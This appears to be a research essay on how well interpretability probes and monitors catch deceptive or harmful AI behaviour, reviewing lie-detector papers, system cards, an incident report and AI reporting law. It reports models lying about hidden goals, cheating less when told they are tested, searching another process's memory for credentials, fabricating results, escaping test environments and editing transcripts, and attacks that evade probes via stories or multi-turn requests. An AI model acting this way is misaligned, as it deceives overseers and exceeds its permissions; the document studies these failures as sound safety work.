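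The same kind of probe did far worse on models trained to lie. Cooney and colleagues built 13 models that act on a hidden belief, such as that the user is a woman, and deny it when asked. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest answers it leaves unflagged. For the Apollo-style probe, the median fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52, where chance is 0.5. The AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the scores still partly separated lies from honest answers, but the threshold, set on ordinary chat answers, was in the wrong place. A language model that read the models' reasoning reached 0.82, partly because the researchers had kept only lies that were visible in that reasoning.

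Hollinsworth's group tested seven of the same types of hidden behavior and one of its own, and got better results with more training data and larger probes. The AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of the eight models, but only 0.63 for one trained to underperform at mathematics. A much simpler method, which compares how likely the model is to admit or deny lying when asked, did about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 against 0.908 for the probes.

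### When the data change

Google DeepMind's probes for cyberattack requests give the clearest picture of how error rates depend on the data. Kramár and colleagues trained most of them on short prompts and tested them on, among other things, prompts averaging over 900,000 tokens, in which they had placed a harmful request before, after or between large amounts of code. These are some of the results:

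| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaging over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe (learns which tokens to weight) | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| MultiMax probe with 20 heads (uses the highest-scoring tokens) | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |
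| Selected probe (highest-scoring window of ten tokens) | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

Averaging token scores fails because it dilutes the signal. If a harmful request has 1,000 tokens that score +10 each and 899,000 tokens of harmless code that score −1 each, the average is −0.99, compared with −1 for harmless code alone. Taking the highest score avoids this, but among 900,000 harmless tokens a few may well score high by chance. Averaging over short windows and then taking the highest window average is a compromise. Training on long prompts also worked, at 22 times the training cost.

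The attention probe misses one attack in ten on short prompts but almost nine in ten on long ones, so a developer who tested it only on short prompts would miss the larger failure. An overall score doesn't reveal much of this problem either. The attention probe's weighted error across all the tests was 3.5%, not far behind the selected probe's 2.6%, because the weighting heavily emphasizes false alarms in ordinary traffic.

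The selected probe's miss rate varied by type of attack. It missed 2.4% of attacks disguised with known jailbreaks (tricks for getting around a model's safeguards), 26% of attacks spread over several turns of conversation, and 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a story. Its false positive rate was 0.7% on ordinary short prompts and 6.7% on harmless questions about cybersecurity.

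A single line of context can change how many lies a probe detects. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so. When the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) identified the user as an enterprise customer, their probe detected 94% of the false denials at a 2% false positive rate. When it identified the user as a free customer, the probe detected 2%. The researchers suggest that the model takes on a different persona for free users, one that doesn't "believe" it has the goal. If so, classifying the denial as honest isn't an error by the probe, but an auditor who tested only that persona would see almost no denials flagged, even though the model has a hidden goal.

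### Who decides which transcripts are bad

Each of these rates compares a probe's outputs with a set of labels, which people rarely write entirely by hand. Cybersecurity experts curated Google DeepMind's short attacks, but the long prompts and many of the conversations are synthetic. In *AgentDecept*, Gemini 3.8 Flash judged each transcript three times. It was also one of the nine models tested, and it wrote extra training examples for the rarer kinds of deception.

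These labels contain errors. METR expects 6% of the labels in one part of its dataset to be wrong. Cooney and colleagues had a model recheck a published set of supposed lies about hazardous science, and its labels differed from the published ones in 34% of cases, possibly because many of the underlying exam questions had wrong answers. Using Claude Fable 5 as the reference, Hollinsworth and colleagues estimate that 0.74% of the labels in the FIBS training data are wrong. Even an error rate that low would matter in a test set, because if 0.74% of the transcripts labeled harmless were actually bad, a perfect probe would appear to have a false positive rate of 0.74%.

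What counts as a miss also depends on the labels. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) observes that many probes described as deception probes are in effect trained to detect lies. FAR.AI says its probes target statements the model believes to be false, not misleading statements that are true. Deception by omission would not lower such a probe's recall, because those transcripts are not labeled as lies.

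The same problem arises when developers test a monitor on the cases their staff have noticed. OpenAI reported that its monitor flagged every transcript that employees had flagged independently. GovAI, a research organisation, objects in *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* that this means little if employees notice only obvious misbehavior. If 100 transcripts are bad and employees spot only the 20 most blatant, a monitor that catches those 20 and nothing else has a measured recall of 100% but a true recall of 20%.

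Bad transcripts are usually too rare for a developer to find the ones a monitor missed by having people read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts. In the example of a million transcripts, five of the 989,906 unflagged transcripts are bad. Someone who read 10,000 of the unflagged transcripts at random would have about a 5% chance of finding even one bad one.

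## What developers disclose in their system cards

System cards rarely give error rates for their interpretability findings, whereas papers on probes publish rates that other people can dispute. Anthropic's 2026 cards contain many examples of what Claude models represented internally while they misbehaved, and a few figures for how often some internal sign appeared. The April and September cards give no reconstruction error or miss rate where they describe the procedures behind these findings, and they report only one control test whose result resembles a false positive rate.

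The year's main system cards cover Claude Mythos Preview (April), Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June), Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (September), and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (November). Fable and Mythos models with the same version number are the same model with different safeguards, so a finding about the internals of one applies to the other.

### Reading the top 1% of transcripts

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a search for signs of misconduct in the model's activations during training. The researchers trained a sparse dictionary on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model and used it as follows:

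1. An automated system built pairs of contrasting texts for a list of concepts, including reward hacking, deception, evaluation awareness and distress, and used them to find matching features. The researchers added other features they had noticed while reading individual transcripts.
2. From time to time, they sampled transcripts from the later stages of training and recorded the highest value that each feature reached in each transcript.
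3. They flagged a transcript if this value was at the 99th percentile or above, relative to a reference sample called the calibration set.
4. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into clusters. The researchers removed clusters where the feature was active for a dull reason, for example because the model was reading about deception or writing a story about a liar.
5. They filtered the remaining clusters for worrying behavior and read the most worrying ones themselves.

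In one case they found this way, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A feature that the researchers labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active while the model considered this workaround. The solution was valid, so checking only the result would not have flagged it. Anthropic was concerned that rewarding such a solution could teach the model to ignore restrictions that it represents as moral.

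Because the threshold is relative, the number of flagged transcripts doesn't indicate how often the model misbehaves. Each feature flags about 1% of any transcripts that resemble the calibration set, however the model behaves in them. With 50 features that peak independently, the search would flag about 39% of transcripts at least once. But if the model deceived someone in 5% of transcripts in both the calibration set and the new sample, a perfect deception feature would flag only the top fifth of those cases.

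As with the Gemini probes, taking the highest value also raises the chance of a false alarm on long transcripts.

None of this matters much if the aim is to find problems and fix them, which Anthropic sometimes did. But finding few alarming cases would have been weak evidence that few existed. To interpret such a result, a reader would need to know how many features and transcripts the researchers used, what was in the calibration set, and how many transcripts were left after each step. The share discarded in step 4 alone would roughly indicate the false alarm rate. Anthropic's description of the method omits all of this, as well as the dictionary's size and variance explained.

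Anthropic could have measured a miss rate with a reasonable amount of extra work. It also looked for reward hacking in training by other means, so it could have counted how many of those known cases the features flagged. The same card does report an error rate for an ordinary monitor that judges agents' transcripts. The monitor wrongly flagged about 2% of harmless runs in a test with covert side tasks.

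### What an active feature contributes to a bad action

The best-quantified results in the April card come from steering, in which researchers add a feature's direction to the model's activations and count what changes. In one session, Mythos Preview lacked the credentials it needed to sign a piece of code, so it searched for them in the memory of another running process. A feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active at several points. Moderately amplifying this feature made the model search for credentials less often, because it more often stopped and refused. Suppressing the feature also reduced the searching, apparently because the model no longer came up with the risky option.

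In other settings, moderate amplification made misconduct more common, while stronger amplification made it less common. Anthropic suggests that these features represent both the forbidden action and a negative feeling about it. So if a developer reports that a deception feature was active during a lie, readers can't tell whether the feature made the lie more likely, made it less likely or only represented it.

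Anthropic also reports some failures. Its researchers had difficulty tracing changes in behavior during training to particular internal representations, because the effects of single features kept changing. Searching the training data for key phrases worked better in some cases, but the card doesn't give the number of attempts. The researchers did all this work on early versions of the model and caution that the final one may behave differently.

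### Evaluation awareness in 7.6%, 29% or most of the audits

A model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic therefore measures this recognition, called evaluation awareness, in its automated behavioral audits, in which another AI model puts the target model through staged scenarios. For Mythos Preview, the researchers first removed transcripts in which the scenario itself mentioned testing. They then generated a text explanation of the activation at one token just before each of the model's replies, and graded the explanations for signs that the model took the situation for a test.

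By this measure, 83.0% of turns contained no sign of awareness, either in the explanation or in what the model wrote. Another 9.4% were ambiguous. The remaining 7.6% showed awareness, but in most of these the model never mentioned it.

The share is much higher when the researchers count longer stretches of text. Some unspoken awareness appeared in 28.7% of the separate conversations within the audits and in a majority of complete investigations. A low rate per turn adds up over a conversation, just as false alarms per step add up over an agent's run. Anthropic notes that some investigations ended with a "debrief" containing more open discussion of testing, which would inflate the figure for complete investigations.

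The card's closest equivalent to a false positive rate comes from a control set of 465 transcripts, with about 2,700 turns, in which Anthropic's own staff used the model for coding. The explanations indicated awareness in only seven turns, or 0.3%. This is reassuring, but the audits often involve dramatic situations such as an impending shutdown, and coding sessions mostly don't. Anthropic acknowledges that real situations with higher stakes might produce more false signs. If the false positive rate in those situations were 3%, false signs could account for more than a third of the 7.6%.

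The researchers also built a probe for evaluation awareness, using prompts with and without a statement that the situation was a test. They describe it as somewhat noisy and only weakly correlated with the judgments based on text explanations. The weak correlation means that either at least one method is often wrong or the two measure different things. The card then presents four examples on which the two methods agreed. Agreement makes those four more credible, but the overall percentages come from the explanations alone.

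In the summary of the June card, Anthropic described Mythos 5's rates of evaluation awareness as significant and announced more detailed measurements. It also said its interpretability analyses indicated that the model knew some of its reckless actions were transgressive. Digital Applied (2026), a company that summarized the card, reports that the model was silently aware of being graded in about 24% of training episodes and actively exploited this in 6% of episodes. Those percentages cover only coding environments with a high risk of grader gaming, so they can't be compared with the 7.6%.

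### The September card's ten patterns

By September, Anthropic was using an AI agent to do much of the reading. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes an investigator based on Claude that reads a transcript and can request text explanations of the model's activations. It looks for places where the explanations differ from what the model wrote or add something to it. Claude groups the findings into patterns, and people review them. Each pattern also gets a rating from one to five for how much the explanations reveal about the model's motives.

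The card lists ten patterns. In some, the model leaves out a caveat that it internally represents as important, or represents an action as approved by the user when it wasn't. In another, it makes something up while internally representing it as fabricated. Anthropic concludes that none of the ten indicates a significant misalignment concern, but it doesn't report the number of transcripts, the frequency of any pattern or any of the ratings.

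A frequency would be hard to interpret anyway, because the researchers ran the investigator on transcripts that behavioral monitoring had already flagged. Most of the transcripts and all of the activations came from an early snapshot of the model. In September, interpretability was used to explain transcripts selected for the model's visible behavior, whereas in April the features were used to select the transcripts. An investigator used this way can't discover misconduct in transcripts that behavioral monitoring missed.

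The two examples in the card differ in how much the explanations add to the transcript. In one, the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game and wrote that version two "wins decisively" in its runs, although it had no tool for running code. The explanations described the experiment as made up, but a careful reader of the transcript could have inferred this, and so could the network that writes the explanations. In the other, the model supported a lonely user over many simulated months, and the explanations called the conversation a graded exercise although nobody had mentioned grading. This is new information if true, but such explanations often contain false claims.

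The next part of the same card is much easier to check because it states the sample behind its claim. To look for deliberate underperformance on tests of dangerous abilities, Anthropic randomly drew 500 transcripts from biology and chemistry tests and 300 from cybersecurity tests. A grader model read them, without access to activations, and rated none above 1 out of 10 for underperforming on purpose. If the grader recognises such behavior, which is a big assumption, then by the 3/*n* rule it probably occurs in fewer than 0.6% of transcripts from the biology and chemistry tests and fewer than 1% of those from the cybersecurity tests.

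### How the 1-to-10 score works

The November card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 turns the investigator's findings into percentages:

1. The automated audit produces a transcript of the model in a staged scenario.
2. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews the transcript together with readouts of the model's internal state.
3. A judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10 on several dimensions, one of which is evaluation awareness. A score of 1 means that the readouts contain no sign of the state. Scores of 2 to 5 mean that the evidence is weak, or that the state is present but unconnected to anything the model does. Scores of 6 or more mean that the readouts connect the state to a concrete choice or action.
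4. For each dimension, Anthropic reports the share of transcripts that score 6 or more.

For evaluation awareness, the share was 43% for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, posted on the forum LessWrong on November 12, cheema (2026) credited Anthropic with measuring evaluation awareness but argued that its wording and incomplete results leave it unclear how common awareness is. The post also criticized Anthropic for giving almost no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on the model's behavior. Neither Anthropic nor anyone else commented on the post.

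The first criticism seems right to me. The 43% excludes transcripts in which the model recognised the test but acted no differently, since those score 5 or less, so the share with any awareness could be anywhere from 43% to 100%. Even if Anthropic published the scores from 2 to 5, readers couldn't calculate that share, because those scores combine weak evidence of awareness with awareness that had no effect. Asking the judge for two scores, one for whether the model was aware of the test and one for whether that awareness changed its behaviour, would fix this.

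The percentages also depend on how often the procedure is wrong. Suppose it detects a share *s* of the transcripts in which awareness really shaped a choice, and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others. If the true share is *p*, the reported share is

*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*), so *p* = (reported share − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

If *s* were 80% and *f* were 10%, a reported 43% would mean a true share of 47%, and Opus 5's 32% would mean 31%. If *f* were 30% instead, the true shares would be 26% and 4%. The scoring rule defines a score of 6, but readers also need *s* and *f* to work out the true share from a reported percentage.

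The error rates could also differ between models. If the readouts are text explanations, as in September, each model needs its own network to produce them, and a network that writes about tests more readily would raise its model's score even if the models were equally aware. The sample must also be large enough to distinguish the scores, which at the usual 95% level takes about 370 transcripts per model for 43% and 36%, and about 18,000 for 36% and 35%.

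### Whether awareness changes what the model does

A transcript can score 6 or more whether awareness made the model behave better or worse. The September card includes both. In one pattern, the model silently recognized a test and behaved well. In another, it took an unauthorized action because it had decided that the environment was fake.

What an audit result means depends on whether a model behaves better or worse when it thinks it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of audit transcripts, but never in the 43% where this awareness shaped its choices. Its misconduct rate in the other 57% is then 3.5%, which may be the better forecast for deployment if deployed models rarely think they are being tested. If instead the misconduct happened mostly because the model thought nothing was real, the forecast should be below 2%. This breakdown could still mislead, because the scenarios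 that look most like tests may also be the ones with the strongest temptations. To measure the effect of awareness, researchers have to change it and keep everything else the same.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), published a day before cheema's post, reported a small experiment of this kind. It used a honeypot, a task with a tempting way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the prompt began with a line stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. The same line barely changed Fable 5.1's cheating rate, which was 57% without it and 53% with it.

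The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the result very tentative. It covers one environment, and the added line was the change that had looked most telling in earlier work. Telling a model that it is being tested may also affect it differently from letting it guess. Still, a fivefold drop is large, and an audit score alone wouldn't show it.

Researchers can also change a model's evaluation awareness by editing its activations. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misaligned behavior on its existing tests fell to 0%. Jack Lindsey's team then subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from the model's activations, and the rate rose to roughly 8%. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which recounts this, warns that the intervention may have side effects, so some of the 8% could reflect damage to the model rather than hidden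 misalignment. Subtracting unrelated directions of the same size would be a sensible control. Anthropic also ran alignment tests with this kind of steering on Mythos Preview, so it has a method for producing the estimate that cheema asks for.

### OpenAI and Google

Two recent OpenAI documents deal with what models write rather than with their activations. One is a report on a July 2026 incident in which agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their test environments and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, found that the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" do not appear in the report's 51 pages. The other reports how far a monitor can rely on GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning, which OpenAI found less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

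In the incident report, OpenAI stated that the monitor it now runs on written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This claim covers only one incident. Judging the monitor also requires knowing how often it alerts the team to harmless activity, since a monitor that raised an alarm every day would have caught this incident too. Henry adds that outside investigators found agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, which is an argument for having some evidence that is harder for agents to edit.

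An incident report has a different purpose from a system card, and OpenAI has published detailed interpretability research elsewhere, including its work on persona features in GPT-4o. Google DeepMind's most useful figures likewise come from a research paper, the one by Kramár and colleagues on probes for Gemini. The documents in this table are therefore not of the same kind, but they show which figures the labs have chosen to publish where:

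| Document | What it reports | Reconstruction error | False positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview card, flagged training transcripts | Three example cases | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Anthropic, Mythos Preview card, evaluation awareness | 7.6% of audit turns | Absent | Control only: signs in 0.3% of coding turns | Absent |
| Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 card, investigator | Ten patterns, two examples | Absent | Absent | Absent |
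| OpenAI, report on the July incident | Nothing about activations | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| Google DeepMind, paper on Gemini probes | Errors on several kinds of prompt | Doesn't apply | 0.7% of ordinary short prompts | 8.6% of short attacks |

The Gemini paper has the most complete row, partly because people can usually agree on whether a prompt asks for help with a cyberattack, while there are no known correct answers against which to check claims about a model's unspoken thoughts.

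### From taking models apart to doing a job

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have moved away from trying to explain whole models, so readers should expect different figures from them. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was turning to "pragmatic interpretability". The team said it would pick problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and measure its progress on "proxy tasks", such as finding a goal that someone has planted in a model or predicting which prompt change will stop an unwanted behavior.

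The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse dictionaries, judging them by how well they reconstructed activations at a given sparsity. Scores improved, but the team couldn't work out what that meant. A perfect reconstruction would have been valuable but seemed unattainable, and nobody knew how low the error had to be for any particular use. The team learned far more from practical tests, such as the dictionary-based classifiers whose poor results it published in March 2025. Similarly, in the Sonnet 4.5 case, dictionary features were no better at suppressing evaluation awareness than the most effective direction, which came from a single pair of contrasting prompts.

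Google DeepMind regards trying to reverse-engineer models completely as one bet among several. It doesn't argue that people should stop, but it would judge this work by the same practical results. It also acknowledges that a task can be a poor proxy for the real goal. For example, a lie detector that recognises only explicit plans to lie could get a perfect score on a benchmark and miss strategic deception altogether.

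Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar shift a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote on December 3 that the team had long focused mainly on understanding models fully by breaking them down into interpretable parts. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, mainly monitoring for misalignment that models don't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behavior. It still does some basic research on how models think and generalize.

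One of Lindsey's reasons is that written reasoning may become a worse guide to what models are doing. Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another reason is that Anthropic increasingly has to explain real incidents, and these explanations often depend on what the model was "thinking" at the time.

For a team with these aims, other figures matter more than variance explained. If the team offers a monitor, outsiders need its recall and false positive rate on the kind of transcripts it will run on. If the team claims to have found the cause of a behavior, outsiders need to know how much the behavior changes when researchers remove that cause, and how much it changes when they remove something irrelevant. If the team offers a tool for auditors, outsiders need the difference between the auditors' success rates with and without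 it.

Reconstruction error still matters when a developer searches a dictionary and reports no sign of a hidden goal, because the dictionary may lack a feature for that goal. Task scores don't resolve this problem unless the task includes cases where the relevant feature is missing.

If written reasoning becomes less informative, the figure to watch is how many cases an activation monitor catches that a text monitor misses. An activation monitor that catches half of the missed cases would catch five more if the text monitor caught 90 of 100 bad transcripts, and 20 more if it caught 60.

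## What laws, reporting standards and outside reviewers can check

The laws on AI safety reporting in the EU, California and New York don't require developers to report coverage, reconstruction error or miss rates, so they can leave all three out of a system card. EU law comes closest to requiring them, because it sets general quality standards for safety evidence and lets the European Commission obtain the access it would need to measure such figures itself.

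### The EU's Model Report

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Providers can follow a voluntary code to show that they comply. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list.

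That chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) commits signatories to send a Model Report to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for these models, by the time a model goes on the market. The report must include:

- a detailed justification for accepting the model's risks, with the conditions under which it would no longer hold
- all evaluation results relevant to understanding those risks, and how the provider ran and scored the tests
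- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks
- every safety mitigation and its limitations
- any available reports from outside evaluators, or a justification for not using any

Random samples stop a provider from showing only its best cases, but five is very few. A tool that is wrong 20% of the time would still have about a 33% chance of getting all five right (0.8⁵). For an interpretability test, the provider would also have to attach readouts of the model's activations, but the chapter doesn't mention them.

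The AI Office gets the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them. The public gets at most a summary, which signatories have to publish only if it is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information from it.

The chapter also requires evaluations to be internally valid, externally valid and reproducible. An evaluation is internally valid if its result is accurate in the test setting, and externally valid if that result is a good proxy for what the model does elsewhere. It is reproducible if other people can get the same result with the same data, code and conditions. The glossary suggests ways to demonstrate each, such as using large enough samples, labelling blind, describing how the test differs from real use, and giving the AI Office the data and code. A provider who did all this for a probe would almost inevitably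 report its error rates, but providers can choose other ways to demonstrate that they meet the requirements.

The word "interpretability" doesn't appear in the chapter. Its examples of evaluation methods include benchmarks, attempts to break the model's safeguards, and "model organisms" (test models with planted behaviors), but not the analysis of activations. Under the chapter, evaluation teams, including outside ones, should have access to activations and gradients "as appropriate". The chapter also lists a lack of explainability as a possible source of risk.

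I think the chapter still applies to interpretability evidence that a provider relies on. A provider might argue, for example, that it won't lose control of its model, partly because a search of the activations found no deception. The glossary defines a model evaluation broadly, as a technique for assessing systemic risk, so the search probably counts as one, and the provider would have to report how it was done and scored. A probe that blocks dangerous requests is a safety mitigation, and the provider must test how far it works as planned and how far people can get around it. This comes close to requiring a miss rate, but the chapter doesn't prescribe a number and even lets providers express their estimate of a risk as a word such as "moderate".

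### What the Commission can demand

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on August 2, 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. They apply to providers whether or not they have signed the code. Under Articles 91 and 93, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the Commission can request a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance (Article 91), and can request that a provider reduce a risk, restrict a model's availability or withdraw it (Article 93). Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying misleading information in response to a request.

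*Article 92* matters most for interpretability because it allows the AI Office to evaluate a model directly. The office can do this to investigate systemic risks, or to assess compliance when the information it has requested isn't enough. The Commission set out the details in July in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which came into force on August 10, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The office's access may include the model's weights and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while it is running. It may extend to everything the provider's own employees can do.

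The access the Commission can require would be enough to measure a dictionary's reconstruction error, or to remove a component and see what changes. The provider can also be made to stop logging what Commission evaluators do, so they could use a secret test set without revealing it to the provider.

The weights don't include the dictionaries and probes that the provider built to study them. A Commission decision can specify "tools" as well as components, which might cover these. If it doesn't, the evaluators would have to train their own, which takes skilled people and a lot of computing power. Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) puts the evaluation unit at 36 people. When the code came out in 2025, the experts who led the drafting of its safety and security chapter called for 100 staff in the Commission's AI safety unit, in a statement on the Future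 of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. Confidentiality rules may also prevent the public from seeing much of what the evaluators find.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, regardless of capability. Its main duties apply to developers of these models with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the Act defines as risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. With each new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessments of these risks, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The Act lets developers decide what the assessments measure.

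SB 53 also bans "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk from these models or how the developer manages it. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

Suppose a developer writes: "Our dictionary explains 99.96% of the variance, and we found no sign that the model plans to escape our control." If the developer knows that the dictionary misses a third of the content variance, this sentence may be misleading even if both of its claims are true. A developer who had never measured the content variance could reply that it relied in good faith on the field's usual score. The ban is therefore more useful against a developer who hides a bad error rate than against one who never measured it. It might discourage some developers from measuring,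 although the good-faith exemption should protect those who publish an honest estimate that turns out to be wrong.

New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The bill that legislators passed in June 2025 would have made developers keep test records detailed enough for third parties to replicate the tests. This would have been the most useful provision of the three laws for anyone checking interpretability claims. The governor signed the bill that December after agreeing with legislators to replace much of its text with wording modelled on California's law. Developers will have to report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. Violations, including false statements, can bring penalties of up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for later ones.

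### Reporting standards that could carry the numbers

Voluntary standards go into more detail than the laws. STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues published in 2025, is a standard for reporting tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. It asks developers to report:

- what the test measures and which threat it is relevant to
- how they built, graded and scored it
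- which version of the model they tested and how they tried to bring out its full ability
- how the model performed, with the statistical uncertainty
- how people or other baselines performed
- how they interpreted the results

*Evaluation Cards* is broader and mostly automated. Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice, interviewed people who run or use evaluations, and built software that collects published results and flags what is missing. They applied it to 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results. The software computes four signals:

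| Signal | Fields it needs | What the public record looked like |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | Temperature (how random the model's answers are) and maximum output length; for agents, also the test software, plan and limits | 96.5% of distinct results lacked at least one field |
| Completeness | 28 fields, including the benchmark's goals, scoring and limitations | The median benchmark scored 10.7% |
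| Provenance | Whether the developer or someone else ran the test, and known risks of the benchmark | Only one party had reported 98.2% of model–benchmark pairs |
| Comparability | Scores and settings from at least two reports | Scores differed by more than the 5% threshold in 94 of 181 groups reported by several organisations |

For 180 pairs of model and benchmark that both developers and outsiders had reported, the developers' entries contained none of the basic reproducibility fields, while the outsiders' contained 16.6% of them on average. Some of the missing settings may be in documents that the software didn't collect. The 5% threshold also doesn't account for random variation between runs, so not every difference is a mistake. Even so, ordinary benchmarks like these are much easier to describe than a search through a model's activations.

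*Evaluation Cards* also traces each score to the measurement behind it. For example, it links a score of 99.4% on the mathematics benchmark MATH to the subset of questions and the scoring rule used. Interpretability scores need this at least as much. A disclosure that cites the 87% faithfulness of the circuit for indirect objects should state which components the researchers left in place, what replaced the others, and how they calculated the ratio.

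Neither standard was written for interpretability. A version that was would have to add:

- the snapshot of the model, the layers and the tokens examined, and the text used to train the tool
- the reconstruction error where the tool makes a copy, with the formula and the share of variance in the top direction
- how many features, prompts or transcripts there were, how many the researchers examined and how they chose them, including attempts that led nowhere
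- the threshold for raising an alarm and the data used to set it
- the number of known cases, how the researchers obtained them, and how many the method missed
- the number of harmless cases and how many the method flagged
- the result of the same procedure on something meaningless, such as a random direction or a network with scrambled weights

STREAM's baseline could stay, but it would compare the interpretability method with a simpler one, such as plain chat or a monitor that reads text. I would ask for counts rather than percentages, because readers can't work out an upper limit on the miss rate from "0% missed" without knowing how many cases were tested.

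The developer also has to keep enough material for someone to repeat the analysis. In *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, Solozobov (2026) scored how much of the evidence behind an agent's decisions survived in the records of safety tests. Four sets of records that looked alike on the surface scored between 0.458 and 0.833 out of 1, and none of the scored records met the conditions for replaying a decision under changed circumstances. This was a small demonstration on existing records and did not involve activations. For interpretability, the developer would need to keep the exact model snapshot, the transcripts and the tool, but not the activations, because running a transcript through the same weights produces them again. Keeping these materials matters for findings from early versions of a model, such as many of those in Anthropic's system cards.

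### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

An outside reviewer can ask for evidence that no standard requires. On October 20, 2026, METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

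A model's limited ability becomes a weaker reason with every more capable model, because a claim that rests on it no longer holds when ability increases. A claim that rests on safeguards can still hold if the safeguards are good enough. The EU's Model Report is supposed to state conditions such as limited ability.

METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. As before, the miss rate is missing, this time for a whole risk assessment. Without an estimate of how often the assessment would miss a high risk, a reader can't tell how much a conclusion of "low" should reassure them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reader starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that the risk is high, and that the assessment would conclude "low" 95% of the time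 if the risk were low. If it would miss a high risk 70% of the time, a conclusion of "low" reduces that chance only to about 16%. If it would miss one only 5% of the time, the chance falls to 1.3%.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of the public report alone would therefore have been too optimistic about the monitoring. This is one case, and a developer can have good reasons to withhold examples, since they may reveal how to evade a monitor. Publishing the monitor's miss rate would have shown readers the weakness with much less risk of helping anyone evade the monitor.

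### Reviewers inside the companies

Five days before METR's review came out, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they supervise. The company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

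OpenAI followed in mid-November 2026 with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire have published interpretability research, so they have the skills to measure error rates if their scope includes the model's activations.

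The comparison with bank examiners overstates METR's independence, because a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas METR's staff are at Anthropic because the company invited them. The limits on publishing matter more for numbers than for general conclusions. Readers learn far more from "the monitor missed 12 of 40 known cases" than from "the monitor missed some", and a fairly small redaction turns the first into the second. The companies and reviewers could prevent this by agreeing beforehand not to redact sample sizes and error counts.

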